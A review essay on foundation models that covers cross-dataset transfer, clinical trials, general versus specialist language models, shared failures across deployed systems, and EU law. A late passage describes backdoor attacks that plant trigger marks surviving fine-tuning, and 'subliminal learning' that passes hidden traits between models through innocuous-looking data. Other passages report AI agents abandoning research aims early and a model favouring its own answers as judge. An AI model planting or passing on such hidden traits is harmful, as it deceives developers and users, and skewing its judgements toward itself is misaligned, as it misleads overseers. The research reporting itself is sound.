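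Wu froze four pretrained audio models, trained a linear probe on each to separate pain from other causes, and compared them with a set of hand-designed sound features. Wu trained each of these five methods on one of three datasets and tested it on another, covering every pair in both directions, for a total of 30 transfers. In 18 of them, the result was significantly worse than training on the target dataset's own recordings. On average, training on a different dataset lowered the score by 19% to 35%, depending on the method.

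The hand-designed features lost 27%, about the middle of that range, so the loss was not specific to foundation models. Each comparison kept the audio model and changed only the labelled data, so the audit does not show that pretraining was harmful. A developer with even a small local dataset may do better using it than borrowing a larger one.

Conflicting labels help to explain why. Before removing duplicates, Wu found 349 groups of identical recordings that had different labels in different datasets, and in 292 of them the conflict was over whether the baby was hungry. No classifier can match both labels for the same recording, and Ben-David and colleagues' λ represents this kind of conflict. Some of the conflicts may come from careless repackaging of the files rather than from carers who disagreed.

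On the noisiest dataset, by contrast, training on a larger set of cries gave better results than training on the noisy set itself with all five methods, though none of the gains was individually significant. Wu also translated the labels into a shared set of categories and trained on two datasets together, which gave the best result in all four settings tested. Pooling the data without translating the labels lowered scores by up to 37 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the test sets were very small, one with only 30 recordings, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

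### What only a trial can show

All the results so far come from stored data. Retrospective tests like these can show whether a model's predictions hold up at another hospital, and are cheap enough to repeat at many sites. But the stored cases were selected, and nobody acted on the predictions. In practice, doctors may ignore a good model or defer to a bad one (automation bias), and AUROC doesn't measure either effect.

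A silent trial removes the first of these limits. The model runs on new patients as they arrive, but doctors continue as usual. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial of EAGLE, which predicts from a lung cancer slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Patients with the mutation need a different drug. Hospitals often check for it with a rapid test that uses up tissue needed for full genetic sequencing.

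The team fine-tuned a public foundation model, Prov-GigaPath, on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, then tested it on stored slides from there and elsewhere.

| Source of the slides | Slides | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering (home) | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, on three scanners | 241 to 294 per scanner | 0.870 to 0.884 |
| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |
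| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Sweden | 95 | 0.772 |

The overall external score, 0.870, is higher than the home score, but it includes most Mount Sinai slides three times, once per scanner. The home score also combines tumours in the lung (0.90) with tumours that had spread elsewhere (0.75). The Swedish samples came from lung surgery, so 0.90 is the fairer comparison for them, and the drop is about 0.13. That figure is rough because it is based on only 95 slides.

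The silent trial ran at Memorial Sloan Kettering from May to August 2024, and EAGLE scored 0.890 on 197 new lung samples. With cut-offs fixed in advance, the hospital could have skipped between 18% and 43% of its rapid tests with no loss of overall accuracy. EAGLE returned a result in a median of 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test. The trial was good evidence that the model works on new patients at the hospital that trained it. The researchers say the next step must be a trial in which doctors act on the predictions, and they plan to use the data to seek regulatory approval.

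Regulatory approvals are a poor guide to how far foundation models have reached the clinic. Neidlinger and colleagues write that regulators in the United States and European Union have approved more than 100 deep-learning tools for pathology, but the count does not separate out tools built on foundation models, which only entered this kind of software in 2022.

Doctors have used a foundation model's advice in at least one randomised trial. The model, EyeFM, was trained on 14.5 million eye images of five kinds, paired with clinical text. In the trial, 16 ophthalmologists at one centre in China were randomly assigned to work with or without EyeFM as they screened 668 high-risk patients for retinal disease, according to CGTN (2025). *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors with EyeFM diagnosed 92.2% of cases correctly, compared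 with 75.4% for those without. The rate of correct referrals was also higher with EyeFM, at 92.2% compared with 80.5%, and patients in that group were more likely to follow the advice they received.

That is about 17 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, which no test on stored images could have shown. The number of doctors limits the evidence more than the number of patients does, since a few unusually skilled doctors in one group could shift its average. The trial also compared doctors using EyeFM with doctors using no AI, so a model built only for retinal screening might have helped them as much.

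## Head-to-head: general language models against specialist models

Researchers who work with text have often compared general models with specialist ones, which the EyeFM trial did not do. Their results bear on a bolder version of the Stanford group's promise, in which one general language model does specialist work from written instructions alone and nobody needs to build a specialist model.

In 2021 the evidence favored specialist models. Models pretrained on legal or biomedical documents beat general models of similar size on texts from their own field, so companies with large archives had good reason to train their own.

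### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The financial-data company Bloomberg trained a language model with 50 billion weights on 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as news and company filings, and 345 billion tokens of general text (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). Training took 512 graphics processors about 53 days, and *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that it cost $2.67 million.

BloombergGPT and three open general models received the same prompts. On five public financial tasks, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 out of 100. BLOOM, the best of the other three, averaged 54.4. It has more than three times as many weights as BloombergGPT, but only about a third of its training data was in English. BloombergGPT's lead was much larger on Bloomberg's own tests, in which the models judged whether a text was good or bad news for a company or country.

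Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained specifically for finance, on the public tasks. They also listed the best small models that other researchers had trained for each task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company accounts | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
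| Judging sentiment in news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks, by a wide margin on the one that needed the most reasoning. Small trained models were still far better at headlines and names, but they were fragile. The model that scored 82.7 at finding names had been trained on agreements similar to those in the test. The same kind of model trained on general text scored 17.2, less than half of GPT-4's score with no examples.

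Bloomberg had not released BloombergGPT, so Li and colleagues copied its scores from the original paper, and it may not have answered exactly the same questions as GPT-4. They suspected that GPT-4 won because it was larger. Training on financial text had helped BloombergGPT against the models of its day, so the results don't show that such text was useless. They do show that a specialist's lead can be brief. *FinGPT* adds that a finance model becomes outdated as markets change, which makes retraining a recurring cost.

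### Prompting instead of medical training

In medicine, GPT-4 caught up with a specialist model without any change to its weights. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Microsoft with one member at OpenAI, compared it with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine. The comparison used nine sets of multiple-choice questions. With a plain prompt containing five fixed examples, GPT-4 scored lower on seven of the nine. On MedQA, 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, it scored 81.4% to Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%.

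The researchers then built a prompting method called Medprompt. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in a training set, and a program keeps only the reasoning that ends in the right answer. For each new question, the program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them into the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer.

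This prompting method raised GPT-4's score on MedQA to 90.2%. GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine test sets and tied on the other. It used five model calls per question, while Med-PaLM 2 had used as many as 44. Worked reasoning accounted for 3.4 points of the gain, and examples with reasoning written by GPT-4 worked better than examples with reasoning written by clinicians.

A comparison between a general and a specialist model therefore also reflects how much work went into each prompt. Medprompt also relied on medical data, but it looked up labelled exam questions instead of training on them. To avoid tuning the prompt to the test, Nori and colleagues kept a fifth of each set hidden until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on the hidden part. They could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in pretraining, though an earlier check had found no sign of it. Medprompt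 also raised GPT-4's scores on exams in law, accounting and five other subjects by about 7 points on average, but those tests did not include a specialist model.

### Medicine in 2025 and 2026

Medical training still usually improves a model over the general model it started from. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 language models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and gave each a win rate, roughly the share of comparisons in which it beat another model. On questions with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma, with 27 billion weights, had a win rate of 0.50, compared with 0.46 for Gemma 3, the general model it came from. But general models from the leading companies took the top five places, with win rates of 0.62 to 0.66. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth with 0.60, though it came third on open-ended tasks, behind two versions of GPT-5.

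Small specialist models can lose their advantage to a newer general model. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score. Tuning can also make a model worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically tuned version of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it.

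The value of medical tuning may depend on which documents the model is given. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) held everything else fixed and found that medical training added 6.8 points to the score of a 4-billion-parameter model, while adding passages from a medical corpus to the prompt produced no significant gain. In *MedMeta* (2026), where models had to reach the conclusions of reviews of medical studies, MedGemma beat Gemma when both worked from memory, but not when both received source material. Relevant documents can apparently substitute for medical training, but loosely related ones may not.

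For medical images, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports similar results. Specialist models often performed better when used as released, but general models often caught up after light adaptation.

The best recent result for a specialist system comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical tool for physicians. In the study, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

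Part of that lead may come from the set-up. OpenEvidence ran the survey and took the questions from its own users. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, only 149 completed the survey. OpenEvidence's score fell to +14 on questions from a separate benchmark. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairings, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. An earlier study, with questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system and 12 physicians at one institution, found general tools better than specialist ones, including OpenEvidence. In both studies, the kind of tool whose users supplied the questions did better. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may bring different questions to different tools.

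They also had the general models judge the same pairs. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians'. This calls for caution about Medmarks' open-ended results, where GPT-5 models came first and GPT-5 mini was one of the judges, although a model from another company usually judged alongside it. Even multiple-choice scores can change for trivial reasons. On one small dataset, Grok 4's accuracy varied by 11 points when Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options, and by 2 when they simply repeated the test.

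Specialist systems can be expensive to run as well as to build. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were modestly more accurate than language models alone but sometimes used more than ten times as many tokens.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

All of these medical comparisons used models that OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced by September 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the replacements on 50 unpublished problems from working physicists. Each has an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess, and many adapt a calculation that the contributor had already published. One problem is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a result about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. An author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it. Two of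 the weaker models reused the five-dimensional formulas.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list price |

Few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of these problems, which range from fluid flow to quantum gravity. In several cases where GPT-6 Astra first appeared to be wrong, the contributors found mistakes in their own solutions. Web search made only a small difference, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature in pretraining, so this is broad reuse that the Stanford group could only forecast.

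Each model took the test once, so gaps of a few problems could be due to chance. GLM 5.3 did worse with web access than without it, largely because it made a sign error early in a chain of linked problems. No answers were public at the time, but some could have leaked because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The test included no specialist physics model, so GPT-6 Astra's score shows that it can do experts' calculations, but not that it beats a model built for physics.

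The problems extend known techniques, and the test graded only final answers. Because a correct final answer can come from a flawed derivation, the benchmark *PHYRD* (2026) asks models to reproduce published derivations and rework them under changed assumptions. Chandra and colleagues add, from experience they could not quantify, that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related one when the first proves too hard.

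### Calling a specialist as a tool

General models can make specialist ones less central without replacing them. GPT-6 Astra wrote scripts to solve equations numerically, as a physicist would, and BloombergGPT could already turn a plain-English request into Bloomberg's database query language. In this arrangement, the general model interprets the request, picks and runs a tool, and explains the result, while the tool handles whatever needs special data or exact calculation.

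MLGenX's *BioReasoning Challenge 2026* (2026), a cell biology contest organised mainly by scientists at the biotechnology company Genentech, tests how well language models predict whether switching off one gene in mouse immune cells will make another gene more active, less active or neither. Neither the 48 switched-off genes in the test nor the responding genes appear in the training set. The Virtual Cell Challenge left this case largely untested, although models in the BioReasoning Challenge predict only the direction of the change, not its size.

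Teams enter one of three tracks. In the first, they may only write a prompt for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. In the second, they give the same model up to 100 tools, such as databases of gene relationships and predictive models trained on public data. An agent might look up whether the two genes share a pathway, run a perturbation predictor, and use both results to answer. In the third, they fine-tune a smaller open model, which must answer without tools.

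The first two tracks use the same model, so a gap between them would mostly reflect the tools and the design around them, although the second track also allows prompts four times as long. The third track uses different models, so a win there could come from the fine-tuning or the model itself. A preprint released during the contest may also have exposed some of the answers. The organisers banned training on it and required the winners among later entries to share their code.

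Tools matter most where the relevant data are not text. Pretraining cannot give a language model the current state of the atmosphere. Tan and colleagues found that placing a language model inside a numerical forecaster did not help. Calling a forecaster as a tool instead lets each model work with the kind of data it was trained on. The language model inherits the tool's faults, however. If it called a weather model trained without any Category 5 storms, it would pass on a forecast that was too mild unless it had another way to check it. For clinical agents, the 2025 study of medical image models suggests that a very large general reasoning model may be a better base than a small specialist.

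### Work that nobody can mark automatically

A program can check exam answers, physics calculations and predictions of gene responses. Rishi Bommasani, who led the Stanford report, now argues with two colleagues that success on such tasks is a poor guide to performance on open-ended ones. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capabilities will.

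The main evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is an experiment based on two unpublished machine-learning papers, one of them about TabPFN. The researchers gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' write-ups as if they were conference submissions.

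The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their model budget. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

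Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have come out since. The experiment supports the claim that there was a gap in mid-2026, but one round of tests cannot show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with stronger models. The gap doesn't favour specialist models either, since a model built to classify headlines or predict gene responses cannot choose a research question, so the general model's competitor on open-ended work is still a human expert.

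## Field records: how widely models are reused and whether their failures are shared

Researchers need records of actual use to learn how many people build on a model and whether the systems they build fail the same people, because experiments and contests only measure how a model performs on chosen tasks. The Stanford group had few such records in 2021, when it warned that a shared base model would pass its defects on to the systems built on it. The records have improved since, but they cover open models and a few commercial products much better than the rest of the industry.

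### Family trees and download counts

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers post model weights for others to download. It followed the links that developers record between a new model and its "parent". A developer might fine-tune the parent, attach a small adapter to it, or quantise it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, 18 of them made directly from the base model. Of those 18, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned versions, and only two of the fine-tuned versions had descendants of their own. Many other family trees are flatter, with a popular base and a large number of direct copies, while some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

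Information gets lost when one model is derived from another. On average, a derivative model's documentation page is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models have pages with wording such as "automatically generated". The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 recorded inheritances, mostly to looser terms and sometimes against the parent's conditions. Someone who finds a flaw in a base model may therefore struggle to tell which later models inherited it.

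These trees understate how closely models are related. They include only the links that developers recorded, and they treat different sizes of one company's model as separate families, even though the sizes may share much of their training data. They also leave out closed models, which people can use only through the owner's website or programming interface.

Download logs show which developers people rely on. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day. For many figures they also excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is using.

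One of their measures was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to gauge market concentration. It is the sum of the squared market shares, so a monopoly scores 1. A market split equally among four developers scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the score is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52.

Downloads were most concentrated before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of them. Concentration then fell steeply as thousands of hobbyists began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion. It started to rise again in 2025, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of the most recent year's downloads. The most popular model of that year, DeepSeek-R1, had only 2.8%, so open development does not depend on one base model.

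Part of this apparent variety comes from repackaging. Three groups that mostly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of the year's downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted these downloads both ways, once crediting them to the group and once to the original model's developer. It has also become harder to tell whether two base models were trained on the same data. Models with publicly available training data made up 79% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025.

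The biggest gap in these records is closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that these have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) tried to cover both open and closed models by documenting which products depend on which models. For example, Microsoft's Bing search engine depends on GPT-4. By March 2023 they had listed 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications, connected by 356 dependencies. But such a list can include only disclosed dependencies. A bank that sends its customers' letters to a closed model need not tell anyone, so often only the bank and the model's owner will know. The available records establish that reuse is routine, but they can't show what share of the world's hospitals or employers rely on the same model.

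### Counting the people whom every system fails

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, and each employer's software rejects 20% of them. If the three programs' decisions are independent, the chance of rejection by all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so about 8 people are rejected by every employer. If the employers all use the same program and the same criteria, the same 200 people are rejected each time. Each employer rejects 200 applicants in both cases, so none of them could tell from its own records whether the rejections were shared.

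Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this into a score by dividing the observed rate of total failure by the rate that independent decisions would produce. A score of 1 means the systems fail independently, and the shared program in the example scores 0.2 ÷ 0.008 = 25. A high score doesn't prove that a shared component is at fault, because three people reviewing an application independently would all reject an applicant who lacks an essential qualification.

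To isolate the effect of sharing, the researchers varied how much sets of models shared and compared the scores. In one experiment, they used American census survey data to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the three predictors either on the same people or on different people from the same survey. Using the same people generally made the predictors fail the same individuals more often, but accuracy was almost identical, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Checking results by racial group would have missed most of it too, because the effect was much stronger for individuals than for groups.

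They also tested shared foundation models, the case closest to the 2021 warning. The models had to tell from photographs of celebrities whether they were wearing earrings and whether they were wearing a necklace. One pair of models started from random weights, and the others started from CLIP. The models trained from scratch had the most failures in common, though the researchers had expected them to have the fewest. Linear probes on CLIP came next, and fully fine-tuned CLIP models had the fewest. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up the quirks of one small photograph collection, while CLIP's much broader pretraining protected the others.

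On four text-classification tasks using the language model RoBERTa, linear probes again produced more shared failures than fine-tuning. Updating less than 0.1% of the weights gave about the same result as updating all of them, so the number of shared weights does not reliably predict the number of shared failures. The text experiment did not include a model trained from scratch. The two experiments suggest that light adaptation preserves more of a base model's mistakes, but not that using a foundation model always makes failures more alike.

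### Commercial systems that fail on the same items

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared failures in products already in use. It drew on an audit of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, recognising emotions in faces, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. Across 11 datasets, all three systems for a task failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets. The independent rate is the product of the three systems' error rates.

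| Task (dataset) | Best system's error | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Sentiment (YELP) | 4.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On these four datasets, when the best system got an item wrong, both rivals also got it wrong 49% to 59% of the time, so switching suppliers would often not have helped.

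Improvements to the products rarely fixed these cases. Amazon's system improved on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, but the number of items that all three systems got wrong did not change. It corrected 78 such items and made new mistakes on 78 others that its two rivals were already getting wrong. On average, only 10% of a system's improvement came on items that both rivals had missed, although such items made up 27% of its possible improvements.

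Some items are harder than others, and the researchers tried to measure how much this explains the shared failures. The more human annotators disagreed about a face, the more often all three systems failed on it, but the systems also failed together on faces that almost everyone labelled the same way. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of the items would have to be around 3.5 times as likely as average to cause a mistake, which the researchers consider extreme. They also suspected shared training data or base models, but could not test this because the companies disclose very little about how they build their systems.

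They ran a similar analysis on 656 photographs of skin lesions, with two AI models and two dermatologists judging whether each lesion was malignant. The dermatologists' failures overlapped more than the models' did, but the models' overlap depended on skin colour. For the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their failures were independent, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin colour. On images that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together at close to the rate expected from independent failures, which suggests that the difficulty of the images explains much of the models' overlap in this dataset.

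### Four million job applications

The best field record of shared decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, whose software screened 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's employees from random profiles in the pymetrics database. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results for any other job they applied for in the next 330 days.

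The software recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. If it had rejected each application independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have been rejected for all of them, and about 0.02% of people who applied for ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's rejection rate, was also well below the observed rates.

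For comparison, they analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of invented applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies' decisions were independent. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, which weakens the comparison. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' suitability, so some of the excess in the pymetrics data may reflect people who were a poor match for every job they tried.

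A simulation partly answers this doubt. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never sought. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. When the simulated applicants chose more realistically, from jobs that attracted similar people, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

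The shared supplier also made some discrimination harder to see. American guidelines flag a selection process if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all positions, pymetrics' recommendations passed this test. When they checked each position separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants.

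The pymetrics models were small classifiers trained separately for each client, so the study measures the effect of a shared supplier and shared inputs, not of a shared foundation model. An employer that uses a linear probe on a common representation to reject people would be in a similar position, though nobody has published comparable records for that case. The vendor gave the researchers access voluntarily, but they had no data from its competitors and did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations.

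### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can test language models directly, even closed ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models and whose questions had more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

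Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or a base design, by about 7 and 8 percentage points respectively on the larger leaderboard. But accurate models also agreed more often with one another after Kim and colleagues allowed for both factors, so users who consult the best models from different companies get less variety than they might expect. The measure overstates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are nearly right and would tempt any competent test-taker.

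Later studies, using other kinds of question, also found shared mistakes:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Forecasting errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions | Average correlation of 0.77 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | How often models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer | 87% |
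| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) | Questions that all 15 leading models got wrong | 16 of 480, far more than the models' pairwise correlations predict |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Errors of 15 small models in rough numerical estimates | Average correlation of about 0.65 by the measures least affected by extreme values |

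A common remedy is to ask several models and take the majority answer, but this corrects mistakes only if the models make different ones. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Two of these studies cast doubt on a shared base as the main cause. The 15 leading models still failed together far more than expected when the researchers kept only one model per company. Among the small models, those from the same family did not make clearly more similar errors than those from different families. The same pattern could arise because many developers train on similar web text or because some questions are hard for every model. Flaws in the answer key could also produce it, though removing the suspect items changed the small models' shared errors by only about 5%.

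Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on hiring. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés for 30 job descriptions and assumed that each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If all the employers used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got none. If 20 employers instead ranked the applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get none. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

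### Inherited defects and inherited repairs

Shared failure is indirect evidence of inheritance. To observe inheritance directly, researchers can plant a defect in a base model and check whether it survives adaptation. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports such tests on image models using backdoor attacks, in which a few added training images teach the model to associate a small mark with a particular label. The planted bias could survive fine-tuning on a new task, in some settings even when the researchers had deliberately removed it from the new task's data. Biases from natural image features also carried over, including in realistic settings. For the poverty map, this means that an agency's model could still inherit a mistaken association about metal roofs even if its Nigerian labels were perfectly balanced.

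Repairs to a base model can also carry over to models built from it. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested this by fine-tuning a language model with an extra training objective that discouraged bias, then replacing its final layer and fine-tuning it for another task without any bias mitigation. It found that the first treatment could still reduce bias in the second model across tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations from short biographies. A developer who repairs a base model may therefore spare many users from correcting it separately.

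Other researchers doubt that repairing the base model is enough. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed and colleagues, 2022) tested the inheritance hypothesis in language models, and *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) cites it. An agency that adapts a model would be wise to test its own version for bias, even if the developer reports having fixed the original.

Defects may also pass between models through data that look harmless. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as "subliminal learning". They instructed one model, the teacher, to act obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers alone, and the student sometimes showed a preference for cats. The effect appeared when the teacher and student shared the same base model. Filtering the data for mentions of cats would not help, because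 the data contained none.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and that it also appears in open models from Alibaba and Google. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method Aurora's developers used for longer forecasts. If that is right, how developers adapt a model may matter as much as which base model they start from. This is a practical question because many developers train on text written by other models. However, the researchers planted the trait deliberately, so these experiments do not show how often the effect happens by accident.

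### What variety costs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the strongest defence of shared systems in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 1,000 people compete for 800 vacancies, 200 will go without a job whether the employers use one program or several. Sharing also need not make any particular person more likely to be left out. Take three candidates and two employers that hire one person each, in turn. If both use the same random ranking, a given candidate is left out in 2 of the 6 possible orders, or one in three. If each uses its own random ranking, the chance is still one in three, because that candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings.

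They add that a single algorithm is easier to inspect for bias than several different ones, which fits the evidence that repairs spread. But the argument about numbers holds only when the number of places is fixed. It does not apply to skin cancer, where diagnosing one more patient correctly takes nothing from anyone else, or to a voice assistant that cannot understand some of its customers.

Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of the defence. When all employers used the same model, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Sending more applications also helped less, which is fairer to people who lack the time to send many. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose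 at random.

Employers did worst when they all relied on one model picked at random. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. The errors of those models were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their accuracy mattered more than variety. However, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows theoretically that employers who all adopt a more accurate shared algorithm can still make worse hires overall, because a second independent opinion adds information that a second look at the same ranking does not.

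Hedden and Raghavan consider this loss of information the best objection to a shared system. They suggest combining many algorithms into one shared algorithm, but doubt that this is practical. The Colombian test points to another obstacle, since a majority vote among models helps little when they make the same mistakes.

### "Significant generality" in European law

Lawmakers have had to decide when a model is general enough for its developer to have obligations to everyone who builds on it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models". It defines these as models that have "significant generality", are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other developers can build into a variety of systems. The policy group Open Future (2025) quoted this wording during a consultation on the rules. The definition mentions self-supervision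 at scale and closely resembles the Stanford one.

The Act does not say how many tasks a model must perform to count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use criteria that are easier to measure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The law firm Orrick notes in its comparison, *EU Commission* (2025), that an earlier draft had suggested 10²², and it expects the guidelines to keep changing with the technology.

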